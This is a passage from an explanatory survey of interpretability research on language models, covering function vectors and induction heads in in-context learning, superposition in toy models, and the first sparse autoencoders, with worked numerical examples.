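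$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model makes the model perform the task without examples. Across six tasks, it raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also works in quite different text. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means' with an antonym of x in 67.7% of cases, up from 0.3%.

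Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers further computation rather than containing the answer, and that too few layers remain after a late addition to carry out that computation.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson independently found much the same, but took the vector from the residual stream at the end of the prompt instead of from selected heads. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), one model's accuracy at translating English words into French was 4% without examples, 78% with the vector and 88% with examples in the prompt. It is less clear how a model computes such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination of the prompt's examples.

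The heads behind function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But Todd and colleagues found that not all function-vector heads match prefixes in other repeated text. This left open whether they were the fuzzy induction heads described in 2022.

### Copying tokens and copying concepts

Translation was the best example of fuzzy induction in 2022. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) examined translation in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that it relies largely on different heads from those used for exact copying.

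Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama-2-7B splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the word is about to occur a second time, a head that copies one token at a time will make "w" more likely, while a head that copies the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. They patched each head's output into a prompt in which the word had not occurred before, measured both effects, and ranked the heads by each. The two rankings had little overlap. Heads that scored high for single tokens attend to the next token, as in the 2021 mechanism. Heads that scored high for whole words, which the group calls concept induction heads, tend to attend to the end of the next word, where models usually gather information about its meaning.

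In Llama-2-7B, ablating the two groups of heads had clearly different effects. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy lists of random tokens, but it still translated words and gave synonyms. Removing the concept heads left random-token copying intact but greatly reduced the model's ability to translate. It could copy lists of ordinary English words in either case. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a loop in Python code as an equivalent one-line expression. Ablating the token heads of Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

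Feucht and colleagues also compared concept heads with function-vector heads on translation prompts, and found that concept heads supply the content while function-vector heads supply the instruction. They patched the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian into one that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the meaning.

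The division isn't perfect. In both Llama models, the same head ranked highest for concept copying and for function vectors, and some heads copied both tokens and concepts. The results support the idea that models do something like induction on meanings, but they contradict the simplest form of the 2022 hypothesis, in which the heads that copy exact tokens are also responsible for most of this induction.

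### Two meanings of in-context learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores are still correlated, with a typical function-vector head at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

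Because of this correlation, ablating induction heads also removes heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt first ablated heads without correcting for this overlap and found, as Crosbie and Shutova had, that removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones. When they repeated the experiment but spared the top function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

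The comparison is somewhat biased towards function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their effect on few-shot answers but identified induction heads by their attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks to select and test heads reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Crosbie and Shutova often used arbitrary labels such as "Foo", which a model can copy from the prompt, whereas many of the tasks from Todd and colleagues need an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

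Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the definition of in-context learning. Since GPT-3, most researchers have used the term for few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose a more general meaning, the fall in a model's loss over the course of a text, so as not to depend on a particular set of tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt measured this loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, their result reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

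It makes sense that the two measures give different results. Ordinary text is full of names and phrases that recur, so copying lowers the loss at position 500 even if the model learns no new task. In a short few-shot prompt about capitals, copying helps very little. Evidence that induction heads cause the fall in loss therefore doesn't show that they cause few-shot learning.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no heads changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could be essential for developing few-shot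 learning even though a finished model hardly needs them for it, and ablating heads after training can't test this.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested it by changing the training instead. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could predict, which in practice means any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context. For instance, once "ley" has followed "urs", Hapax ignores the loss on "ley" after any later "urs". This rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. The group trained two one-billion-parameter models with the same data and settings, one using Hapax and the other normally.

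Hapax greatly reduced copying. At step 5,000, the normal model continued repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy, and the Hapax model with 13.3%. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so a general loss of training signal did not cause the drop. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly rose above a prefix-matching score of 80%. In the Hapax model, only one head passed 80%, and it did so gradually.

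The Hapax model could still learn from few-shot examples. The group used 34 tasks whose answers the model has to generate rather than copy from the example at hand. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears elsewhere in the prompt by chance. When the group excluded such cases, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same point in training. Function-vector heads also developed in the Hapax model and mattered for its answers.

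Şahin and colleagues then returned to the 2022 score, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500. For the normal model, the score jumped as usual. When they counted only texts in which copying could predict neither token, the jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable, so the phase change in the score mainly reflects the model learning to copy.

This is the most direct evidence against the view that few-shot learning depends on the burst of induction heads. It also weakens the stepping-stone conjecture but does not refute it, because Hapax didn't eliminate prefix matching entirely. The main comparison used one training run per method, although two further seeds and two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Accuracies of around 20% are low, and abilities that need larger models may develop differently. Copying also remains very useful for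 ordinary prediction, since at step 5,000 the Hapax model had a validation loss of 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the normal one.

### What sets the timing of the jump

Transformers learn simpler strategies before they form induction heads. Bietti and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on synthetic data and, as Şahin and colleagues summarise it, saw them progress from general bigram statistics to induction. Edelman and colleagues (2024) used sequences built from two to eight distinct symbols, with new transition probabilities for each sequence so that the model could not memorise them. The model's predictions were uniform at first, then depended on how often each symbol had occurred in the context. In the final stage, which requires induction heads, they depended on which symbols had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

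Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when this happens on natural text. If $B$ is the number of sequences per update and $C$ the number of tokens in each sequence, induction heads begin to form after about

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates, but 407 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the jump forward in updates and delay it in tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

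In the 2022 experiments, models of very different sizes went through the phase change at about the same time. These models had the same context length and, early in training, about the same number of tokens per update. According to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, these similarities alone would make the timing similar.

Whether induction heads form at all depends on repetition in the data. Aoyama and colleagues distinguish its frequency from its reliability. Frequency, $P_A$, is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token in the context. Reliability, $P_B$, is the probability that the same token follows as before. In synthetic text that imitated natural word statistics, the boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was roughly

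$$P_B = 0.156 \times P_A^{-0.378}$$

The reliability required for induction heads to form rises from about 20% when half of all tokens are repeats to about 89% when only 1% are. Reliability matters more than frequency. With a reliability of 10%, induction heads never formed, however common the repeats were. Very short contexts also prevented them from forming. In natural text, none formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

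Other properties of language seem to have a smaller effect. One is the skewed frequency of words, with a few very common and many rare. Chan and colleagues (2022) and Reddy (2024) had found that this skew affects in-context learning in classification tasks, but in Aoyama and colleagues' experiments it mattered only near the boundary, where repetition was barely sufficient. Some dependence of each token on the previous one also appeared necessary, although this result changed with the measure of induction.

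Within the model, an important bottleneck is information about the previous token. The smeared keys of 2022 provided it from the start, and the jump came earlier. Şahin and colleagues supplied this information to a network with random weights by patching in the output of a layer from a partly trained model that had previous-token heads but no strong induction heads. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of normal training. The effect is small, but it suggests that random initialisation already favours certain heads, which develop once the earlier part of the circuit exists.

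The matching and copying steps don't have to be complete at the same time either. Aoyama and colleagues found that a model's accuracy at recalling repeated tokens improves shortly after its heads begin to attend to the right place, as Reddy had also observed. Singh and colleagues (2024) clamped separate parts of the circuit, holding chosen activations fixed during training, to see how each part affects the phase change. Wang and Murfet (2026) instead gave some tokens more or less weight in the loss, and could speed up, delay or prevent induction in a 3-million-parameter model.

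A single jump in in-context learning ability may also be specific to tasks that exact copying can solve. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) trained models on a task that exact copying can't solve, and circuits emerged in several phases.

### The position in 2026

Recent work no longer treats induction heads as the general explanation of in-context learning, but it confirms that they matter for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports prefix-matching scores of 0.869 to 0.978 for the best head in each of eight small open models. Ablating that head reduced performance on synthetic copying, but ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced it as much or more. In Pythia-70M, the reduction was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. Models with stronger induction heads did not gain significantly more from context, although eight models are too few to detect a moderate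 relationship.

Induction heads can also do more than match and copy one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can estimate the next token from the statistics of the context. If its attention weights are large, it counts what followed exact matches of the last few tokens. If they are smaller, it also gives some weight to partial matches, which helps when exact ones are rare. Trained models with a start token also smoothed their estimates, as if they had added a constant to every count. Suppose there are three possible tokens and B has followed A both times so far. Plain counting gives B a probability of 1, while adding 1 to each count gives it (2 + 1)/(2 + 3), or 0.6. This is a form of learning from context, but it is still far from inferring that a list of countries should be followed by their capitals.

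How much a model relies on induction also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that grow deeper during training by copying existing layers, and others that run the same block of layers more than once. Both relied more on induction heads than ordinary models did. In the grown models, most of the strongest induction heads came from a few early ones that the growth procedure had copied. Function-vector heads again appeared later.

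Barez and colleagues describe the causal role of induction heads in in-context learning as established for small attention-only models. In larger models, they say, the mechanism is more complex but keeps the same core principle of retrieving tokens by matching repeated subsequences. That description fits copying, but for few-shot tasks with answers outside the prompt, the better-supported view is that function-vector heads contribute more than induction heads and can develop without a burst of induction-head formation. The direct comparison behind this view covers models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the training experiment only up to 2.8 billion, so applying it to today's largest models is an extrapolation, as the original hypothesis was in 2022.

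## Superposition: more features than neurons (2022)

By 2022 researchers could work out from the weights what some attention heads did, but MLP layers were still mostly opaque. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found a plausible single meaning for only about 35% of the MLP neurons they sampled from ordinary language models, even though they looked only at the text that activated each neuron most strongly. Many of the other neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

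Olah and colleagues had suggested superposition as the explanation in 2020. The idea was popular but had little evidence. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using artificial data whose features they had chosen.

### Two hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis is the common assumption that a network represents features as directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis is plausible because each layer begins with a matrix multiplication. If a feature is a direction, a neuron can therefore read it with a single dot product. A feature represented this way may still be a complicated function of the input.

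Under the superposition hypothesis, there are more of these directions than dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A network might tolerate interference if features are sparse, or rarely active. A feature for Martin Luther King, for instance, would be inactive on most tokens. The network would then behave like a noisy version of a much larger one in which every feature had its own neuron.

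The first hypothesis can be true without the second, since a model might represent fewer features than it has dimensions.

### The toy model

The toy network has to squeeze $n$ features into $m$ dimensions, with $m < n$, and then recover them. Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

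where $W$ compresses the input to $m$ numbers and its transpose expands them again. Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance $I_i$ that represents how useful each feature is:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

If only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, the loss becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\bigl(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

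The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum measures interference between them. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions adds to the loss, and the network never does better by storing more than $m$ features. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add no loss as long as one feature is active at a time, and a negative bias can remove the effect of small positive ones. Sparsity matters because it makes inputs with several active features rare.

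In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, and gave feature $i$ an importance of $0.7^i$. A linear network stored the five most important features and ignored the rest. A ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and eventually the most important ones did too.

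### Five features in two dimensions

If five equally important features are each active 5% of the time, their best arrangement in two dimensions is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so each feature has an overlap of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 with two others and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 with the remaining two.

Suppose for simplicity that the vectors have length 1 and that an active feature always has the value 1. If only the first feature is active, $W^\top W x$ is

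$$(1,\ 0.31,\ -0.81,\ -0.81,\ 0.31)$$

The squared errors add up to 1.5. The ReLU sets the two negative entries to zero, which leaves an error of 0.19. A bias of −0.31 removes the other two unwanted entries but also lowers the correct one to 0.69, for an error of 0.10. If the network makes the vectors about 20% longer and lowers the bias to −0.45, the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The alternative is to store two features perfectly and ignore the other three. The error is then 0 if the active feature is stored and 1 if it isn't, which averages 0.6. The pentagon is clearly better, but only because of the ReLU. A linear network with a pentagon could at best reduce the error to 0.6, by shortening its vectors.

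When two features are active, the pentagon does much worse:

| Squared error | One active | Two neighbours active | Two non-neighbours active | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features stored, three ignored | 0.60 (average) | | | 1.20 |
| Pentagon, no bias | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Pentagon, bias −0.31 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| Pentagon, longer vectors, bias −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 1.30 |

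The network does badly when two features that aren't neighbours are present together. Their vectors largely cancel, and what remains points towards the feature between them. With the longer vectors, the network outputs 0.45 for that feature, which is absent, and zero for the two that are present. The settings that are perfect for single features therefore do slightly worse on pairs than ignoring three features altogether.

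Which arrangement is better depends on how often features are active together. If each is active 5% of the time, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs and exactly two in about 2%. Ignoring the rare cases of three or more, the pentagon with longer vectors has an average error of about 0.03, compared with 0.15 for storing two features. The pentagon loses this advantage as features become more common.

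### Phase changes and geometry

Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to switch abruptly between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. They called this a phase change. It is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $I \le 1$, and let each be active with probability $p = 1 - S$. Without a bias, ignoring the second feature costs $Ip/3$ on average. Storing the two in opposite directions produces errors only when both are active, and costs $p^2(1+I)/6$. Superposition is therefore better when

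$$p < \frac{2I}{1+I}$$

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, this means $p$ below about 18%. As $p$ falls below that threshold, the better of the two weights for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly, again without a bias, and found that some of the transitions are gradual. When both features are important and common, the best solution can be to give them nearly the same direction. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the phase diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions.

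With more features, the networks formed regular geometric shapes. The group measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. In a pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension. When the group trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another.

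The shapes distort when features differ in how often they occur. If one feature of the pentagon becomes rarer, the others move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network drops it and stores the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Features that tend to occur together usually get perpendicular directions, while features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. The group suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model and "too elegant to be true" of real networks.

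### Computing in superposition

Storing features is less demanding than computing with them, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to calculate absolute values. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but the group gave it 100 features of decreasing importance.

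When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. In between, the layer had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the monosemantic ones mostly served the most important features. This mix resembles real networks. The result also shows that a layer can do useful nonlinear computation on more features than it could if each neuron served only one.

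One method the networks used was to make interference one-sided. For example, a neuron might read two features with weights 2 and −½ and write to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but an unwanted 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the neuron adds the correct 1 to the second output and only 0.25 to the first. Another neuron strongly inhibits the second output whenever the first feature would interfere with it, and the final ReLU sets the resulting negative number to zero.

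Absolute value is a simple function that treats each feature separately. Features in a language model have to interact, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the model's computation could work in the same way.

### What the mathematics guarantees

Two mathematical results make superposition plausible at a larger scale, but they guarantee different things.

The first concerns near-orthogonal vectors. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but if we allow every pair a small overlap, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with $m$. The existence of these directions doesn't guarantee that a network can read many features at once, because small overlaps add up. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.036. If 100 other features are active with value 1, their combined interference is typically about 0.36,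 which is no longer negligible.

Compressed sensing deals with this second difficulty. It is the study of how to recover a long vector from a shorter projection of it when most of the entries are zero. If at most $k$ of $n$ entries are nonzero, recovery is possible with a number of dimensions proportional to

$$k \log(n/k)$$

and, in the settings that Elhage and colleagues consider, not with fewer. The projection matrix also has to approximately preserve the lengths of sparse vectors, and the recovery method solves an optimisation problem for each vector. A single network layer is much weaker than that, so compressed sensing shows that the information survives compression, but not that the next layer can use it.

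The bound also limits superposition. If each feature is active with probability $p$, then $k$ is about $pn$, and the required number of dimensions is proportional to $n\,p\log(1/p)$. The number of recoverable features therefore grows linearly with the number of dimensions, not exponentially. Up to an unknown constant factor, about 22 features per dimension can be recovered if $p$ is 1%, and about 145 if $p$ is 0.1%.

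### Why polysemantic neurons are not proof

Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that some neurons respond to several features. If a layer has more features than neurons and represents them linearly, some neurons must be polysemantic. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without having more features than neurons.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if two features have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) across two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. But there are no more features than neurons, and the directions are perpendicular, so a rotation separates the features without error. *Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same point about neural codes in general, which can involve every neuron in every feature without superposition.

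A neuron may also respond to a single concept that people don't recognise. Elhage and colleagues could not entirely rule out a deep similarity between cats' paws and the fronts of cars, though they thought it more likely that the network had grouped unrelated features. A network could also encode information nonlinearly, in which case counting directions would be the wrong approach.

The better arguments for superposition are indirect. Large language models store facts about many obscure people, presumably more people than the models have neurons. The toy model also predicts that rarer features lead to more polysemantic neurons. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers detect rarer things and do have more polysemantic neurons. Neither argument measures how much superposition real models have. The evidence from neurons is still in dispute. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in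 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features that sparse autoencoders recover.

### Removing superposition or undoing it

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues described two strategies for dealing with superposition. Researchers could train models without it, or work out the feature directions of an ordinary model after training. They could also combine the two.

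In the toy model, removing superposition is easy. A penalty on the size of the hidden activations is enough, at the cost of a higher loss. For language models, the group had already tried a gentler approach in *Softmax Linear Units*, published three months earlier. They replaced the activation function in the MLP layers with

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

in which large activations suppress smaller ones. A vector concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A network that spreads a feature over many neurons therefore weakens it. This seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller.

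Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU restored the lost performance in models of up to 50 billion parameters. To test interpretability, some of the paper's authors judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers.

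The normalisation step probably restored performance by allowing superposition again. It rescales the whole vector, so it can enlarge features that SoLU had made small. Elhage and colleagues examined about a thousand activations of one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more often unrelated to those words. This check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to read by hiding others in small activations. The group later lost confidence in the measure because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

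The experiment provided some evidence for superposition. Performance fell when the architecture discouraged superposition and recovered when it allowed superposition again. The group called this evidence circumstantial.

Recovering the features after training does not affect the model's performance, but nobody knows in advance how many features to look for. The task is a form of dictionary learning, which takes many activation vectors and looks for a set of more directions than neurons, such that each vector is a sum of a few of them. For a large language model, Elhage and colleagues expected a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and perhaps a thousand or more times as many features as neurons. Sparse autoencoders later became the usual tool for finding these features.

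Finding the directions doesn't remove all the effects of interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that interference also affects the weights between features, and that this is a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general rather than on one example.

Researchers wanted a complete set of features mainly for safety. If they could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that no feature related to deception takes part in a particular circuit.

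### Whether every feature is a direction

A complete list of feature directions would fully describe a model only if the model represented everything as directions. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version is that some or many features are directions, and the strong version is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers the weak version well supported. Much research also assumes that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Smith argues that finding many interpretable directions doesn't establish either the strong version or this assumption.

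One problem is that the world may not divide into simple concepts. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A method with room for more directions could instead learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle". This longer list would conceal how the model works. Another problem is that some directions may make sense only within a computation. A program's loop counter, for example, has a clear role, but no one could identify it from the program's inputs and outputs.

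Smith's most serious objection, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero might choose a move because a long search through possible continuations favours it, yet the program may represent only the decision and not the reason for it. This weakens the argument that a language model must have a direction for every obscure person it can describe, and it means a model could pursue a goal without having a feature for it. AlphaZero is an extreme example, though, because its search runs outside the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

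Elhage and colleagues also considered nonlinear representations, but expected them to be rare because a network would usually have to unpack them before computing with them. Researchers have since found some that are curved or circular.

None of this rules out finding many important features as directions. The weak hypothesis may be enough for researchers trying to discover whether a model represents something dangerous. To guarantee that it doesn't, they would need something close to the strong hypothesis, which is hard to test. In the discussion below the essay, Smith says the strong hypothesis seems to predict a fixed set of true features on which sufficiently good methods should converge. Smith knows of no evidence for this, even in toy models.

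## The first sparse autoencoders on language models (2022–2023)

Dictionary learning, the usual method for finding features, is older than language models. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to rebuild patches of natural photographs as sums of a few learned patterns. The patterns were short edges at various angles, similar to what many cells in the visual cortex respond to. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to word embeddings, writing each word's 300-dimensional vector as a sum of at most five vectors from a dictionary of about 2,000. The five for "tie" lay close to words about clothing, sports leagues, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) learned a single dictionary for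 all 12 layers of the transformer language model BERT. One dictionary vector responded to "left" as a verb. By layer 4, its activation alone could separate the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

After *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic group also spent considerable time on the other strategy, training models without superposition. They gave it up because neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) explains this with a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data has four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for just one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly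 but must otherwise guess among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82 nats. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The group also trained language models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, and these neurons were still polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

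Traditional dictionary learning solves a separate optimisation problem for every vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this with one pass through a small network, so it can handle billions of vectors. Bricken and colleagues also preferred SAEs because a powerful algorithm might recover features that the language model cannot access. An SAE is only about as powerful as an MLP layer, which makes this less likely.

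Given an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $m$ latents, where $m$ is usually larger than $n$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\bigr)$$

The bias $b_d$ centres the data, each row of $W_e$ looks for one pattern, and the bias $b_e$ sets how strong the pattern must be to get past the ReLU and make the latent active. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

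The columns $d_i$ of $W_d$ are the dictionary vectors. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

over many activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is an L1 penalty, which makes it costly to use many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each $d_i$ must have length 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every latent and double every dictionary vector, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

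For example, suppose that activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three vectors, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$. The rows of the encoder are (1, 0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1.25), every encoder bias is −0.1, and $b_d$ is zero. If the activation is (0.4, 1.6), the latents are

$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.4 + 1.2 - 0.1) = 1.5\\ f_2 &= \text{ReLU}(2.0 - 0.1) = 1.9\\ f_3 &= \text{ReLU}(-2.0 - 0.1) = 0 \end{aligned}$$

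The reconstruction is 1.5 × (1, 0) + 1.9 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 1.52), which has a squared error of 0.04² + 0.08² = 0.008. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.34 and the loss is 0.348.

Since there are more dictionary vectors than dimensions, other latents could produce the same activation. The penalty decides between them:

| Latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
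| (2.8, 3.0, 1.0) | (0.40, 1.60) | 0 | 0.68 | 0.680 |
| (1.6, 2.0, 0) | (0.40, 1.60) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.360 |
| (1.5, 1.9, 0) | (0.36, 1.52) | 0.008 | 0.34 | 0.348 |

The loss is much lower with two active latents than with three. But the lowest loss in the table comes from a slightly wrong reconstruction, because making the latents a little too small reduces the penalty more than it increases the error. This bias, known as shrinkage, is one reason later SAEs replaced the L1 penalty.

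In the example, the encoder row for $d_1$ differs from $d_1$ because it also uses the second coordinate, to correct for $d_2$ pointing partly away from $d_1$. With $d_1$ alone as the encoder row, the result would be 0.4 instead of 1.6. Bricken and colleagues found that trained SAEs make similar corrections when the encoder and decoder can differ. When several latents had similar dictionary vectors, their encoder rows were further apart than those vectors, which helped keep the latents from firing for one another's features.

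### Training and dead latents

To collect training data, Bricken and colleagues ran their language model on 40 million passages and took the activations at 250 tokens from each. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that each batch came from many texts. They then trained the SAE for a million updates on batches of 8,192, without reusing any vector. More data seemed to make the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

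A common problem is dead latents, which are zero on every input. Training changes a weight according to how a small change would affect the loss. If the ReLU outputs zero for all inputs, a small change to the latent's weights has no effect, so these updates can't make the latent active again. It takes up space in the dictionary without representing anything.

Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At four points in the first 100,000 updates, they looked for latents that had not fired during the previous 12,500. For each one, they picked an activation at random, favoring those the SAE reconstructed badly by making the probability proportional to the square of the loss. They scaled this activation to length 1 and made it the latent's new dictionary vector. They pointed the latent's encoder row in the same direction but gave it only a fifth of the average length of the live latents'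 rows, so that the latent would at first fire weakly and barely disturb the others. Resampling lowered the loss and produced more interpretable latents, but it also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if they did it too often.

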